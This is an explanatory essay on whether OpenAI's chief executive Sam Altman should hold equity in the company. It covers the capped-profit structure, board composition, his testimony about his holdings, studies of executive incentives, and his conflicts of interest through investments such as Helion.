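# Should the chief executive of a company building AGI own shares in it?

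## What Sam Altman owns in OpenAI, and why he took no shares

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, benefits all of humanity. Today the nonprofit controls a for-profit company with outside shareholders, and Sam Altman, one of the founders, is chief executive of both. He says he owns no shares in the company directly.

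Altman's lack of shares is unusual, because founders who still run their company normally hold a good deal of its equity (shares that rise and fall in value with the company). Investors usually want them to, because a founder with shares loses money when the investors do. OpenAI's nonprofit parent complicates this, because a chief executive building AGI may have to choose between what pays shareholders and what the mission requires, for example by holding back a product that seems unsafe. The more shares he owns, the more reason he has to side with the shareholders. But a chief executive with no shares still wants something from the job, and a director, an investor or a state attorney general (the official who supervises charities) may find it harder to work out what that is.

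Some of Altman's co-founders do own shares in OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, who was its chief scientist for several years, estimated his stake at about $7 billion when he testified in May 2026 in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026), which reports his estimate, puts OpenAI's value at $852 billion. A letter to Altman from the House Oversight Committee (2026) cites a Reuters report from the same month that another co-founder had disclosed a stake of nearly $30 billion. At that valuation, the two men own roughly 0.8% and 3.5% of the company.

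### The capped-profit structure of 2019

In 2017 the founders, including Altman, decided that computing power would cost far more than donors would give, and they discussed setting up a for-profit arm in which they would hold equity. Altman testified that Musk wanted control and most of the equity (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Altman objected to the proposed split on behalf of Sutskever and Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president. He told jurors he "really wanted to stand up for Greg and Ilya" (Bloomberg, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, 2026). The talks ended without agreement, and Musk left the board in February 2018.

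In March 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced its for-profit arm, a partnership called OpenAI LP, which it described as a "capped-profit" company. The nonprofit's board controlled the partnership, whose first duty was to OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles. All investors and employees signed an agreement that this duty came before their own returns, even if it cost them their whole stake. This warning appeared in a large purple box at the top of the paperwork.

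Investors and employees could earn a return, up to a limit. OpenAI set the limit for first-round investors at 100 times their investment. An investor who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and anything beyond that went to the nonprofit. OpenAI negotiated the limit with each partner in advance and expected to offer lower multiples in later rounds.

A hundredfold return is very large even by the standards of venture capital, and below that cap a holder had the same reason as any other shareholder to want the value to rise. The cap reserved returns above it for the nonprofit, but OpenAI relied on two rules to limit the influence of directors' financial interests. Only a minority of the nonprofit's board could hold financial stakes in the partnership at any one time, and only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where the investors' interests and the mission might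 conflict, including every decision to pay out money to investors and employees.

### Counting the directors

On the *All-In* podcast in May 2024, Altman said he had taken no equity in OpenAI because its board needed a majority of disinterested directors. Anyone can test this explanation by counting the disinterested directors on the board.

| Board | Directors | Most who could hold stakes under the 2019 rule | Employees on the board |
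|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | 8 | 3 | 3 (Altman, Brockman, Sutskever) |
| November 2023 | 6 | 2 | 3 (Altman, Brockman, Sutskever) |
| November 2026 | 11 | 5 | 1 (Altman) |

On a simple count, the explanation fails for March 2019, because the three employees were a minority of the eight directors and could all have held stakes. It could still hold if the stake of Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation, one of the first investors, counted as his own. Hoffman was a non-employee director, so he and the three employees would have made up half the board, and one of the four could not have held a stake. OpenAI's announcement did not define "financial stakes". The more natural reading leaves Hoffman out, because money returned to a charitable foundation does not belong to its founder, but a cautious lawyer might have counted him.

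The board had shrunk to six members by November 2023, when it dismissed Altman and took him back five days later. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, and the insiders were the same three employees as before. Three of six is not a minority, so the rule would have barred all three employees from holding stakes at once. If Brockman and Sutskever both had stakes by then, which seems likely given what Sutskever now holds, the board complied with its rule only because Altman had none. But OpenAI could have allowed all three to hold stakes by appointing one more outsider, since three of seven is a minority.

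The explanation therefore fits the later board better than the one in place when the partnership began. Altman may have wanted a margin in case outside directors left, as several did. That would be a sensible reason, though a weaker one than having no choice.

Having no stake also let Altman keep his vote on payouts and on any conflict between the investors and the mission, since the voting rule excluded directors with a stake from those decisions. On the 2023 board, if Brockman and Sutskever had to sit out such a vote, Altman was one of only four directors left to decide it. He counted as disinterested because the rule covered only financial interests, although his job and standing as chief executive could easily depend on the result.

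### The recapitalisation of October 2025

OpenAI gave up the capped-profit arrangement when it completed its recapitalisation, which exchanged the old partnership interests for ordinary shares. Taylor (2025) announced in *Built to benefit everyone* on 28 October 2025 that the nonprofit had become the OpenAI Foundation. The for-profit became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which is legally required to weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' returns. The Foundation controls the Group through its power to appoint all of the directors and replace them at any time.

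Altman testified that OpenAI removed its caps on returns because its leaders had changed their view of what the company needed to stay competitive, according to Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026). All holders now own the same kind of stock, with no limit on what it can earn.

At the closing, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the Group, worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft held roughly 27%. Current and former employees and investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation's figures imply that the whole company was worth about $500 billion, Microsoft's stake about $135 billion, and the employees' and investors' shares about $235 billion. The Foundation also has a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

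That split doesn't show whether Altman received anything, since a chief executive is an employee and his shares would be counted in the 47%. The evidence that he did not is his own word, which he has given repeatedly since. In October 2026, a year after the closing, he said he still held no direct equity. That also means he has not received the 7% stake that press reports in 2024 said he was in line to receive.

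The 2019 rules on directors' stakes have most likely lapsed. OpenAI lists ten independent directors and Altman on the Foundation's board, and its public description of the new structure doesn't limit how many of them may own shares or bar those who do from voting. Both rules were in the partnership's paperwork, and OpenAI has replaced the partnership's capped interests with stock. The Foundation's bylaws may still define "independent" in a way that restricts shareholding, and an attorney general or a large investor could ask whether they do.

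The answer hardly matters for Altman now. Under the old rule, five of eleven directors could hold stakes, and he is the only employee among them. The Group's board would have nine or ten members, because OpenAI planned to keep first one and then two of the Foundation's directors off it so that they would serve only the Foundation. The limit there would be four. The need for a disinterested majority may have been a reason not to give him shares in 2019 or 2023, but it would not stop the board from doing so now.

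The new structure has also blurred the distinction the old rules made between financial interests and the mission. In 2019 the partners wanted payouts, while the nonprofit represented the mission and had a claim only on what was left above the caps. The Foundation now owns the same stock as other shareholders and uses it to fund its charitable work, so even a director with no personal shares governs a body that grows richer whenever the share price rises.

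### What he has said, from the Senate to *Vanity Fair*

Altman made his best-known statement about his holdings on 16 May 2023, when he testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee about regulating AI. Senator John Kennedy suggested that Altman made a lot of money. "No. I'm paid enough for health insurance. I have no equity in OpenAI," Altman replied, according to the official Senate record. He later told Kennedy that he did the job because he loved it.

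Altman's reply suggests a token salary, far below what the head of a company this size could command. He also denied having a direct stake, meaning shares in his own name or in the name of an entity he controls, and nothing that has come out since contradicts him. But he did have indirect exposure, meaning he stood to gain or lose through a fund that owned shares in OpenAI.

Altman's stake in OpenAI came through Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he was running when he co-founded OpenAI. A Y Combinator fund invested in OpenAI, and Altman has an interest in that fund. If OpenAI doubles in value, so does the fund's holding, and his interest gains in proportion. Unlike a direct shareholder, an ordinary investor in such a fund has no vote over the shares it owns, but he gains financially in much the same way.

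In December 2024 Altman told the journalist Bari Weiss about a second indirect stake in OpenAI, which he had held through a fund run by the venture capital firm Sequoia and had since sold. If he still held it when he testified to the Senate in May 2023, his answer there left out two fund holdings.

By 2025 Altman was saying in public that he wished he had taken shares. The following May he had to defend under oath his statement to the Senate that he had no equity in OpenAI. In cross-examination, Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, challenged the statement as untruthful because it left out Altman's indirect interest. Altman confirmed that he had that interest through Y Combinator, Bloomberg reported. Accused more broadly of misleading people, he replied, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." His lawyers later filed a brief objecting to what they called "a parade of unsubstantiated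 allegations", according to Tech Brew. After Molo named several people and government bodies to whom, in his view, Altman had lied, the judge reminded the jury that "lawyers' questions are not evidence", the Daily Journal reported. The jury rejected the suit within days (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Because the suit was about breach of charitable trust, the jury did not have to decide whether Altman's Senate answer was complete.

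Altman's answer to Kennedy was incomplete because it left out his interest in a fund that held OpenAI shares. Tech Brew went further and wrote that Altman, it now appeared, did have an equity stake when he testified, which treats an interest in a fund as ownership of its shares. Most people in finance would keep the two apart, and on that usage "I have no equity in OpenAI" was accurate. But Kennedy's question was about money, and someone who wanted to know whether Altman stood to gain from OpenAI's success would have concluded that he did not. Altman could have prevented this by adding a sentence about the fund.

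How much the omission matters depends on the size of the holding. Altman described it in October 2026 as a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure", which could describe a wide range of amounts. For scale, one ten-thousandth of OpenAI is worth $85 million at a valuation of $852 billion, though this is not an estimate of what he has. To settle the matter, a director or an attorney general would ask which fund it is, what fraction of it belongs to him, and whether, as a former head of Y Combinator, he has a claim on the share of profits that fund managers usually keep. If he does, he could gain more than his investment would suggest.

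Altman told jurors that he gave the nonprofit $3.75 million when it started, and then gave early employees "a multiple of that" in equity interests he held. The nonprofit had no shares at that time, so these were presumably interests in other companies.

In an October 2026 interview with *Vanity Fair*, Altman called going without shares a mistake, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* (Dina, 2026). He said that most people do not think about the world that way, and that having no equity had turned out to be a "big trust-destroying thing". He added that he used to be very motivated by money and still likes nice things, but there is nothing more he wants to buy. The magazine disclosed on air that its parent company has a content deal with OpenAI.

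As an account of how people reacted, this is believable. A large shareholding is an easy motive to understand, and because Altman had none, people looked for other motives. During the 2017 talks, his co-founders Brockman and Sutskever had already written to ask him whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and how it related to his political goals. He told the court that he had been thinking of running for governor of California. When the *Vanity Fair* interviewer asked whether he did the job for power, Altman said that "would be closer to true" and went on to talk about having the most interesting and impactful job in the world and wanting to leave a mark.

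## Deciding whether to give the chief executive shares

OpenAI's directors have discussed giving Altman shares, and the talks became public in September 2024. *OpenAI Discusses Giving Altman 7% Stake in For-Profit Shift* (Bloomberg Law, 2024) reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the plans, that the company was considering a 7% stake for him as it restructured into a for-profit business. The terms were still under negotiation and the grant might never happen, according to *OpenAI weighs shift to for-profit entity, 7% stake for Sam Altman* (InvestmentNews, 2024). OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $150 billion, so the stake would have been worth $10.5 billion. *Sam Altman could be in for a massive payday* (Smith, 2024) cites estimates that his existing fortune was between $1 billion and $2 billion.

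Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, confirmed that the directors had discussed whether equity for Altman would help the company and its mission, but said that "no specific figures have been discussed nor have any decisions been made". Altman told staff the same week that there were no plans to give him a "giant equity stake", according to an employee's account in Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), *Sam Altman denies reports he will get a gargantuan equity stake*.

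These accounts can all be accurate. Executives, investors or their advisers could have been discussing 7% before anyone proposed a figure to the board, and until the board voted, Altman could truthfully say that there were no plans. The staff could therefore learn little from his denial about what he might receive later.

### Why investors wanted him to have a stake

Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Altman and his chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, both told staff that investors were concerned that he had no shares. A source told Goldman, Hays and Kopytoff (2024), in *Why investors want startup founders to own equity*, that investors were "pushing hard" for him to have some. Andy Harrison, who runs the venture capital firm S32, told them that investors would typically worry if a chief executive's interests were not aligned with the shareholders'.

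Shares give a chief executive what investors call "skin in the game". Investors cannot watch him from day to day, and he may spend their money on projects that bring him attention and earn them nothing. If he owns 7% of the company, wasting $1 billion costs him $70 million. Sam Altman, who owns no shares in OpenAI, would lose nothing directly, although the board could dismiss him for the waste.

Owning shares also gives a chief executive a motive that outsiders can understand. By 2024, Altman had occasionally told interviewers that he wished he had taken equity so that people would stop asking about it, and he now regrets going without it.

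Karthee Madasamy, a venture capitalist, told Goldman and colleagues that a founder in Altman's position would typically still own 7% or more. Mark Zuckerberg owned 28.2% of Facebook when it filed to go public. Jody Thelander, a pay consultant, put the median stake at about 6.5% for male founders whose companies had raised more than $90 million. That median is a weak comparison for OpenAI, which was trying to raise $6.5 billion in a single round, because each round usually shrinks a founder's percentage. Founders of companies that have raised that much probably own less.

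When a chief executive receives shares matters more than what percentage he receives. Founders normally receive their shares when the company is worth very little, and most of the shares' later value comes from growth the founders helped bring about while holding them. Altman would have received $10.5 billion for growth that had already happened. That part of the grant could reward his past decisions but not influence them. Only his 7% of later gains and losses could affect what he decided, so a board considering such a grant would do well to value the two parts separately.

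### The personal cost of a delay

The main argument against shares rests on the same arithmetic. Suppose that OpenAI's safety staff want to hold back a new model for six months, and that the delay would lower the company's value by $10 billion. A chief executive who owned 7% of the company would lose $700 million by agreeing, while one with no shares would lose nothing. The chief executive with shares would similarly lose money by choosing slower growth.

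A cap on investors' returns creates the same problem, because shareholders gain if it is removed. OpenAI still had its caps in September 2024, when the board was discussing a new structure and equity for Altman. If he had expected shares, he would have had a personal reason to want them uncapped. He took no shares when OpenAI removed the caps in October 2025, which makes the removal easier to defend, although his interest in the Y Combinator fund may have risen in value as a result.

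Tracy Barba, an ethicist at Santa Clara University, told Goldman and colleagues that investors and company leaders may begin to put financial returns ahead of AI's long-term consequences for society. Altman made a similar argument in 2017, when he said that OpenAI was a nonprofit because "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders".

A chief executive without shares can still want to avoid delay. The source who described the investors' pressure also said that Altman was resisting it and telling them not to invest if they didn't understand "the intrinsic motivation of getting to helpful AGI faster". If this second-hand account is right, the motive Altman offered in place of money also gave him a reason to hurry.

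Altman has also said there is nothing more he wants to buy. If he means it, $700 million would not sway him much, which somewhat weakens the argument against giving him shares. It also weakens the investors' argument for giving him shares, because a man who doesn't care about losing $700 million will not run the company more carefully to avoid losing it. A board would contradict itself if it told investors that shares would motivate him but told the public that they wouldn't influence him.

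In 2025, OpenAI accepted a rule that the directors of OpenAI Group "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders" on questions of safety and security. The wording comes from Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, quoted in Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. If Altman owned shares, the rule would forbid him, as a director, from considering their value when voting on whether to release a risky model. But nobody can check what a director is thinking about when voting. A chief executive also decides many things before they reach the board, such as how much time the safety staff get for testing.

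### Private gain from a charity's assets

Under OpenAI's articles of incorporation, the nonprofit does not exist for "the private gain of any person". Opponents of the restructuring took the title of their April 2025 open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, *Not for Private Gain* (Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and colleagues, 2025), from that phrase. The signatories included ten former OpenAI employees, the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart and Lucian Bebchuk of Harvard Law School.

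They mainly objected to OpenAI's plan, later dropped, to end the nonprofit's control of the business. They also asked the attorneys general to find out whether any director would receive equity or another personal interest, direct or indirect, in the new company. They mentioned the reported 7% stake and Altman's denial without claiming to know which was right. And they wanted a majority of the board to have no personal interest in the business, direct or indirect. Altman would not count toward that majority because of his interest in the Y Combinator fund, though he would be only one director.

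*The OpenAI Files* (2025) is a collection of documented complaints about OpenAI from two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project. It objects to the removal of the cap on returns, arguing that the cap existed so that the proceeds would go to humanity if OpenAI built AI able to do all human work. Removing the cap helped every employee and investor whose returns might otherwise have reached it.

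In *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI's lawyers answered a similar petition from a separate group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations. They denied that anyone had diverted charitable assets to private use. They wrote that the nonprofit had transferred assets to the for-profit arm in 2019 in return for a stake of equal value, based on an independent valuation. Employees' stakes served the mission, they argued, because OpenAI could not otherwise recruit and keep the people it needed. The lawyers cited Mozilla, whose nonprofit foundation owns the company that makes the Firefox browser, as a precedent for a charity that works through a business.

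Recruitment is a good reason to give shares to engineers, whom competitors were offering very large sums. It is a much weaker reason to give them to Altman, who had stayed for years without any. A board that wanted to give him shares would need to show that they would improve his decisions or reassure investors enough to outweigh the drawbacks.

The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, would bear part of that cost. Its shares were worth about $140.2 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). If OpenAI Group issued new shares to give Altman 7% of the company, every existing holder's percentage would shrink by 7%, and the Foundation would lose about $9.8 billion at that valuation. The Foundation made about $41 million in grants in 2025. It would break even only if giving Altman the shares made the company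 about 7.5% more valuable than it would otherwise be. Unlike private investors, who may risk their own money, the Foundation's directors would be risking money they hold for the public.

### Evidence from studies of executive pay

*Performance Pay and Top-Management Incentives* (Jensen and Murphy, 1990) estimated that a chief executive's wealth changed by $3.25 for every $1,000 change in the value of the shareholders' investment. At that rate, a chief executive who wasted $10 million would lose about $32,500. The estimate included the effects of pay, options (rights to buy shares at a fixed price), shareholdings and the risk of dismissal. Shareholdings accounted for more of the incentive than pay or dismissal did, even though most chief executives owned a very small fraction of their company.

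By this measure, Altman's lack of shares is less unusual than it seems when he is compared with other founders. With a 7% stake, he would gain or lose $70 for every $1,000 change in the company's value, more than 20 times Jensen and Murphy's estimate. Having no shares therefore puts him closer to the chief executives they studied than the proposed grant would have. But their figure measures only how strongly a chief executive is tied to shareholders, so a board can't use it to judge whether a stronger tie would be good for anyone else.

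Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in 1991 how a stronger incentive can make a job's results worse. In their model, a worker divides his effort between a task the employer can measure and one the employer can't. He will put in some effort for a fixed wage, and he doesn't mind how he divides it. Once the employer pays him for the measured task, every hour he spends on the other one costs him money, so he neglects it. If the work is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best contract in the model is a fixed wage.

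At an AGI company, the share price measures commercial success well and safety badly. It falls when customers leave or a court awards damages, but it doesn't rise when careful testing prevents an accident and nobody hears about it. If safety is essential to the job, a salary without shares is close to what Holmström and Milgrom would recommend. Altman fits their model imperfectly, because in the model a worker on a fixed wage has no reason to prefer one task over another, while Altman wants to reach AGI soon and have a lasting influence.

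The 2008 banking crisis provides a test with real chief executives. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, recorded the shares and options that the heads of 95 American banks and other lenders held at the end of 2006, and calculated how much each would gain if the share price rose by 1%. They compared these figures with the banks' results during the crisis, adjusting for each bank's size and earlier performance.

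| | Gain per $1,000 added to the company's value | Gain from a 1% rise in the company's value |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives studied by Jensen and Murphy | $3.25 | not given |
| Median bank chief, 2006 (Fahlenbrach and Stulz) | $10 | $0.5 million |
| Average bank chief, 2006 (Fahlenbrach and Stulz) | $24 | $1.1 million |
| Altman, had he received 7% at $150 billion | $70 | $105 million |

Banks did worse when their chief executives had more money tied to the share price. An increase of one standard deviation in that amount (a typical difference between one bank and another) was associated with share returns 9.6 percentage points lower between July 2007 and December 2008. Return on equity (profit as a percentage of shareholders' capital) was 10.5 percentage points lower. Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no such link for larger cash bonuses or options after allowing for other differences between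 the banks.

These chief executives did not foresee the crisis, and most kept their shares. They lost an average of $31.5 million each, although the median loss was only about $5 million. James Cayne had held $1.06 billion in Bear Stearns shares and options, and Richard Fuld had held $911.5 million in Lehman Brothers shares and options. Fahlenbrach and Stulz suggest, as one possible explanation, that chief executives with more shares took risks they believed their shareholders would welcome, but were wrong. The prospect of sharing the loss had not made them careful enough to avoid it.

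This evidence is a correlation from one crisis in one industry. Only the dollar value of the chief executive's stake was reliably linked to the bank's share returns, not the percentage of the bank it represented. A board also can't assume that the effect grows in proportion for a stake that would have gained $105 million from a 1% rise in the share price, about 200 times the gain for the median bank chief executive. Still, anyone who argues that a large shareholding makes a chief executive careful has to explain why it didn't do so at the banks.

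Banks resemble AI companies in that their failures harm other people. Deposit insurance protects a bank's customers, so shareholders can keep the profits from a risky loan and leave the insurer with part of the loss. Fahlenbrach and Stulz note earlier research suggesting that tying bank chiefs' pay more closely to the share price could therefore make the financial system less stable. More than half of the banks in their original sample of 98 received public bailout money.

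For an AGI company the gap could be much larger. If an accident did $2 trillion of damage, OpenAI's shareholders could lose at most what their shares were worth, about $852 billion at the valuation of May 2026, and other people would bear the rest. A chief executive with 7% would lose about $60 billion, which gives him a strong reason to avoid an accident that would destroy the company. He has much less reason to worry about harm that nobody could trace to OpenAI, or about a small chance of a disaster that did far more damage than the company was worth. How well shares would protect the public therefore depends on how much of the harm the share price would reflect.

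### When colleagues hold shares

Altman has abstained from taking shares, but other people at OpenAI have stakes in it. Co-founder Greg Brockman's is worth nearly $30 billion, or about 3.5% of the company, and he told the court in May 2026 that he had invested none of his own money, according to AP's *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026). A delay that lowered OpenAI's value by $10 billion would cost Brockman about $350 million and Altman nothing. Many other employees also have stakes, including some of the people whose advice Altman would need before deciding whether to delay.

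Some evidence suggests that the chief executive's shareholding matters most. Fahlenbrach and Stulz also examined the four best-paid executives below each bank's chief and found no link between those executives' shareholdings and the bank's results. If OpenAI works in a similar way, keeping shares from Altman does more than keeping them from Brockman would. Altman also has a vote on the board, which Brockman no longer has, and he can vote for a costly delay with no shareholding of his own at stake.

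Owning no shares removes a chief executive's own conflict of interest, but he still depends on employees who may have one. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, virtually all of the company's employees supported his return. The groups that petitioned California's attorney general in 2025 attributed this support to the employees' financial stakes. OpenAI's lawyers called the claim "outrageous" and said there was no evidence for it. The public evidence isn't enough to separate the employees' loyalty from their financial interest, and many probably felt both. Whatever their motives, they showed that they could help overturn a board decision. A chief executive who planned to do something that would cost employees billions of dollars would have to consider whether they would still support him or leave for a competitor.

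### The postponed listing

A large stake in OpenAI might have made it harder for Altman to rule out a stock market listing in 2026. OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a listing in June (AP, 2026). The listing could have valued the company at $1 trillion, making a 7% stake worth $70 billion, and it would have made the shares much easier to sell. In September Altman ruled it out for that year, telling Fortune that concerns about AI safety made it "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He added that OpenAI had to be able to make decisions that were not obviously in its shareholders' interest.

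If the argument against granting shares is right, we would expect a chief executive without them to behave this way. But Altman also had ordinary commercial reasons to wait. The *New York Times* had reported in June that OpenAI was leaning towards a delay, and that one of the main reasons was the listing of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, whose shares had jumped and then quickly fallen. Markets were still unsettled in September because of the war in Iran. A chief executive with $70 billion at stake might well have waited too, in the hope of a better price.

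Altman went further in his *Vanity Fair* interview, recorded the same day he spoke to Fortune and published in October. He said that OpenAI would put its mission first even after a listing, and that it was willing to accept slower revenue growth than it could achieve. When asked what would happen if the company missed its profit targets and the share price dropped, he replied, "Then it falls. Maybe it falls a lot, I don't know," Dina reported. An investor could take that answer as a sign of the indifference that "skin in the game" is supposed to correct. Holding back a finished and profitable model on safety grounds while competitors released theirs would be stronger evidence of OpenAI's priorities, since a chief executive would find it hard to give a commercial reason for doing so.

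## Dealing with the chief executive's other investments

A chief executive who owns no shares in his company can still profit from its decisions if he owns part of a business the company deals with. When OpenAI signs a large contract with a supplier, the supplier usually becomes more valuable, and someone who owns a third of the supplier gains a third of the increase. A board therefore can't treat its chief executive as disinterested until it knows what else he owns.

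In May 2026 Musk's lawyer Steven Molo showed the court a document listing Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. The holdings were worth more than $2 billion on 31 December 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). Most of that was in Helion Energy, which is trying to build the world's first fusion power plant and has no revenue. Altman confirmed that he owned roughly a third of Helion, a stake GeekWire valued at about $1.65 billion. He also had $633 million in Stripe, a financial software company, and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which is developing anti-ageing drugs. His stake in the chip maker Cerebras, with which OpenAI has a $10 billion computing deal, was worth only $3.2 million.

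Some of these figures are already out of date. In June, Helion (2026) announced a funding round that valued it at $15.5 billion, up from $5.4 billion. 新智元's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), a Chinese article relaying figures from the *Wall Street Journal*, put Altman's stake in Helion at about $4.1 billion after that round. It also reported that his Cerebras stake had grown more than sixfold, which would make it worth about $20 million.

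Press reports differ on whether Altman still owns shares in Reddit, the discussion site that licenses its content to OpenAI. According to Reuters, the court document showed that he had sold his stake by the end of 2025. Some later articles still list him as owning 12.2 million shares, but *Sam Altman’s decade-old investment in Reddit is now worth over a billion* (Confino, 2024) already gave that number in October 2024. The later articles probably repeat an old figure, and the court document is better evidence.

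### What an overpayment would be worth to him

Suppose OpenAI pays a supplier $100 million more than its product is worth. The supplier's value rises by $100 million and OpenAI's falls by the same amount. A chief executive who owns a share *h* of the supplier gains *h* × $100 million, and if he also owns a share *s* of OpenAI, he loses *s* × $100 million. For an overpayment of *T*, his net gain is (*h* − *s*) × *T*.

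| Chief executive's share of the supplier | Net gain with no OpenAI shares | Net gain with 7% of OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| One third (roughly Altman's share of Helion) | $33 million | $26 million |
| 7% | $7 million | nothing |
| 0.1% | $0.1 million | a loss of $6.9 million |

Shares in OpenAI would do least to discourage Altman from overpaying Helion, the supplier where he has most to gain. The 7% stake that OpenAI considered giving him in 2024 would have reduced his gain from overpaying Helion by about a fifth, and he would need to own a third of OpenAI to gain nothing. His share of a supplier such as Cerebras must be far below 1%, so a 7% stake in OpenAI would give him a good reason to bargain hard with it.

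The formula leaves out taxes, Altman's small indirect interest in OpenAI, and the chance that the board would find out and dismiss him. It also assumes that a contract raises the supplier's value only by the amount of the overpayment. This is often wrong for a start-up, because a deal with OpenAI can persuade other investors to pay more for the start-up's shares.

Altman proposed that OpenAI invest roughly $500 million in Helion, in which he held a stake. The deal would have valued Helion at about $35 billion, more than six times its previous valuation, according to press reports that the House Oversight Committee quoted. On paper, Altman's stake would have risen from $1.65 billion to more than $10 billion. If he had owned 7% of OpenAI and the whole investment had proved worthless, his share of the loss would have been $35 million. No plausible grant of OpenAI shares could have made his potential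 loss as large as his potential gain, so a board has to deal with the outside investment itself.

### Disclosure

A board can't manage a conflict of interest it doesn't know about. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that some of the directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023 thought his failure to disclose his start-up holdings "made it impossible to understand" how he might benefit from OpenAI's deals. The board that took over after his return set up an audit committee to review the conflicts of directors and officers, but it did not publish the details.

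Bret Taylor, the board's chair, testified that Altman had been "forthright" and "proactive and transparent" about his other companies, according to Wegmann, Ramkumar and Jin (2026) in *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO*. Altman may have told the new board more than he told the old one. But the *Journal* also found, according to Shopifreaks' summary in *A WSJ report finds Sam Altman sought OpenAI investment in companies* (2026), that some employees and directors were unaware of, or uncomfortable with, his proposals for OpenAI to work with Helion and the rocket maker Stoke Space. Altman's family office has a stake in Stoke Space, which he approached in 2025 about putting data centres in space. Telling the chair about a holding isn't enough if the directors and staff who assess the deal don't know about it.

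Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, made a similar complaint about the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies. OpenAI launched the fund in 2021 with outside investors' money, and Altman was its legal owner. On the *TED AI Show* podcast in May 2024, Toner said that he had not told the board he owned the fund, while presenting himself as an independent director with no financial interest in the company. OpenAI answered that putting the fund in his name had been the quickest way to set it up and was always meant to be temporary, and that he had no financial interest in it. By then, OpenAI had transferred control of the fund to someone else. Even if Altman had no financial interest in the fund, the directors could not have checked this without knowing that he owned it.

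A board should also ask about the chief executive's debts and his colleagues' investments, which a list of his companies leaves out. Business Today (2026) reported that Altman has stakes in hundreds of start-ups and has pledged some of his shares as security for a line of credit from JPMorgan, which he has used to make further investments. The bank can put pressure on such a borrower if the shares lose value. Brockman has stakes in two start-ups that Altman backed and a percentage of Altman's family fund, according to testimony that the House committee cited. Brockman would therefore not be a suitable replacement if Altman stepped aside from a decision about one of those companies.

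### Recusal and the Helion agreements

Recusal means staying out of a decision because one has a personal interest in it. Altman testified that in late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and vouched for it as a good deal. He chaired Helion's board at the time. In 2024 the two companies signed an agreement about future energy supplies. Altman said he was "recused from it on both sides" and did not sign it. GeekWire reported that when Molo asked what his recusal covered, Altman replied, "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms".

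Molo argued that Altman was using his position at OpenAI to raise the value of his own investments. Altman's account of the recusal is consistent with that, because he had proposed and recommended the supplier before he stepped aside. The employees who took over knew what he wanted, and nearly all of them worked for him. Some were "unnerved" by his later proposal for the $500 million investment. They avoided the Slack channel set up to discuss it because they worried their messages might end up in court.

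In Altman's defence, OpenAI has never bought or received any power from Helion, and he described the 2024 agreement as a way to have the opportunity to buy power later. OpenAI also turned down the investment he proposed, which is good evidence that people there could refuse him. But it agreed to a different deal for the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's electricity by 2035, roughly the output of fifty large nuclear reactors. According to Shopifreaks' summary, Helion used this deal to attract other investors and raise the value of Altman's stake. He told the court that he knew of a second agreement in March 2026, probably this one, but not its details, though he could still gain from it.

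A stricter recusal would have begun earlier. Someone else would have decided whether OpenAI needed fusion power, compared Helion with other suppliers and reported to the independent directors instead of to Altman. OpenAI would have lost some of his knowledge of the industry, but he could still have answered written questions.

Even that would not cover decisions that don't appear to involve Helion. OpenAI's right to buy 50 gigawatts is worth much to Helion only if OpenAI keeps needing far more electricity. If OpenAI held back a model on safety grounds or chose to grow more slowly, it would need less, and Altman's stake in Helion could lose value. Nobody would normally ask him to recuse himself from such decisions, even though they are the kind on which owning no OpenAI shares is supposed to keep him impartial. Altman told the court that he spends "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI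 securing energy and computing power, so he can hardly recuse himself from everything that affects Helion.

### Board approval and the Reddit deal

Altman helped negotiate OpenAI's deal with Reddit while he was one of Reddit's largest shareholders. GeekWire put the deal's value at $200 million. Molo told him that he had an "obvious conflict". Altman answered that the deal had come out of mediation after a threat of legal action, and that the board had asked him to take part because he knew the most about the matter. He said that other people were in the room with him and that the board was to approve any final terms. He called the arrangement "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal".

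The arrangement was closer to board approval than to what most people would call recusal, since the chief executive was negotiating. In board approval, directors with no stake in the deal decide whether to accept terms that an interested person has helped to negotiate. This is a safeguard if the directors can compare the price with similar deals, and OpenAI had signed other content agreements that spring. But directors who see only the final terms don't know what a tougher negotiator could have obtained.

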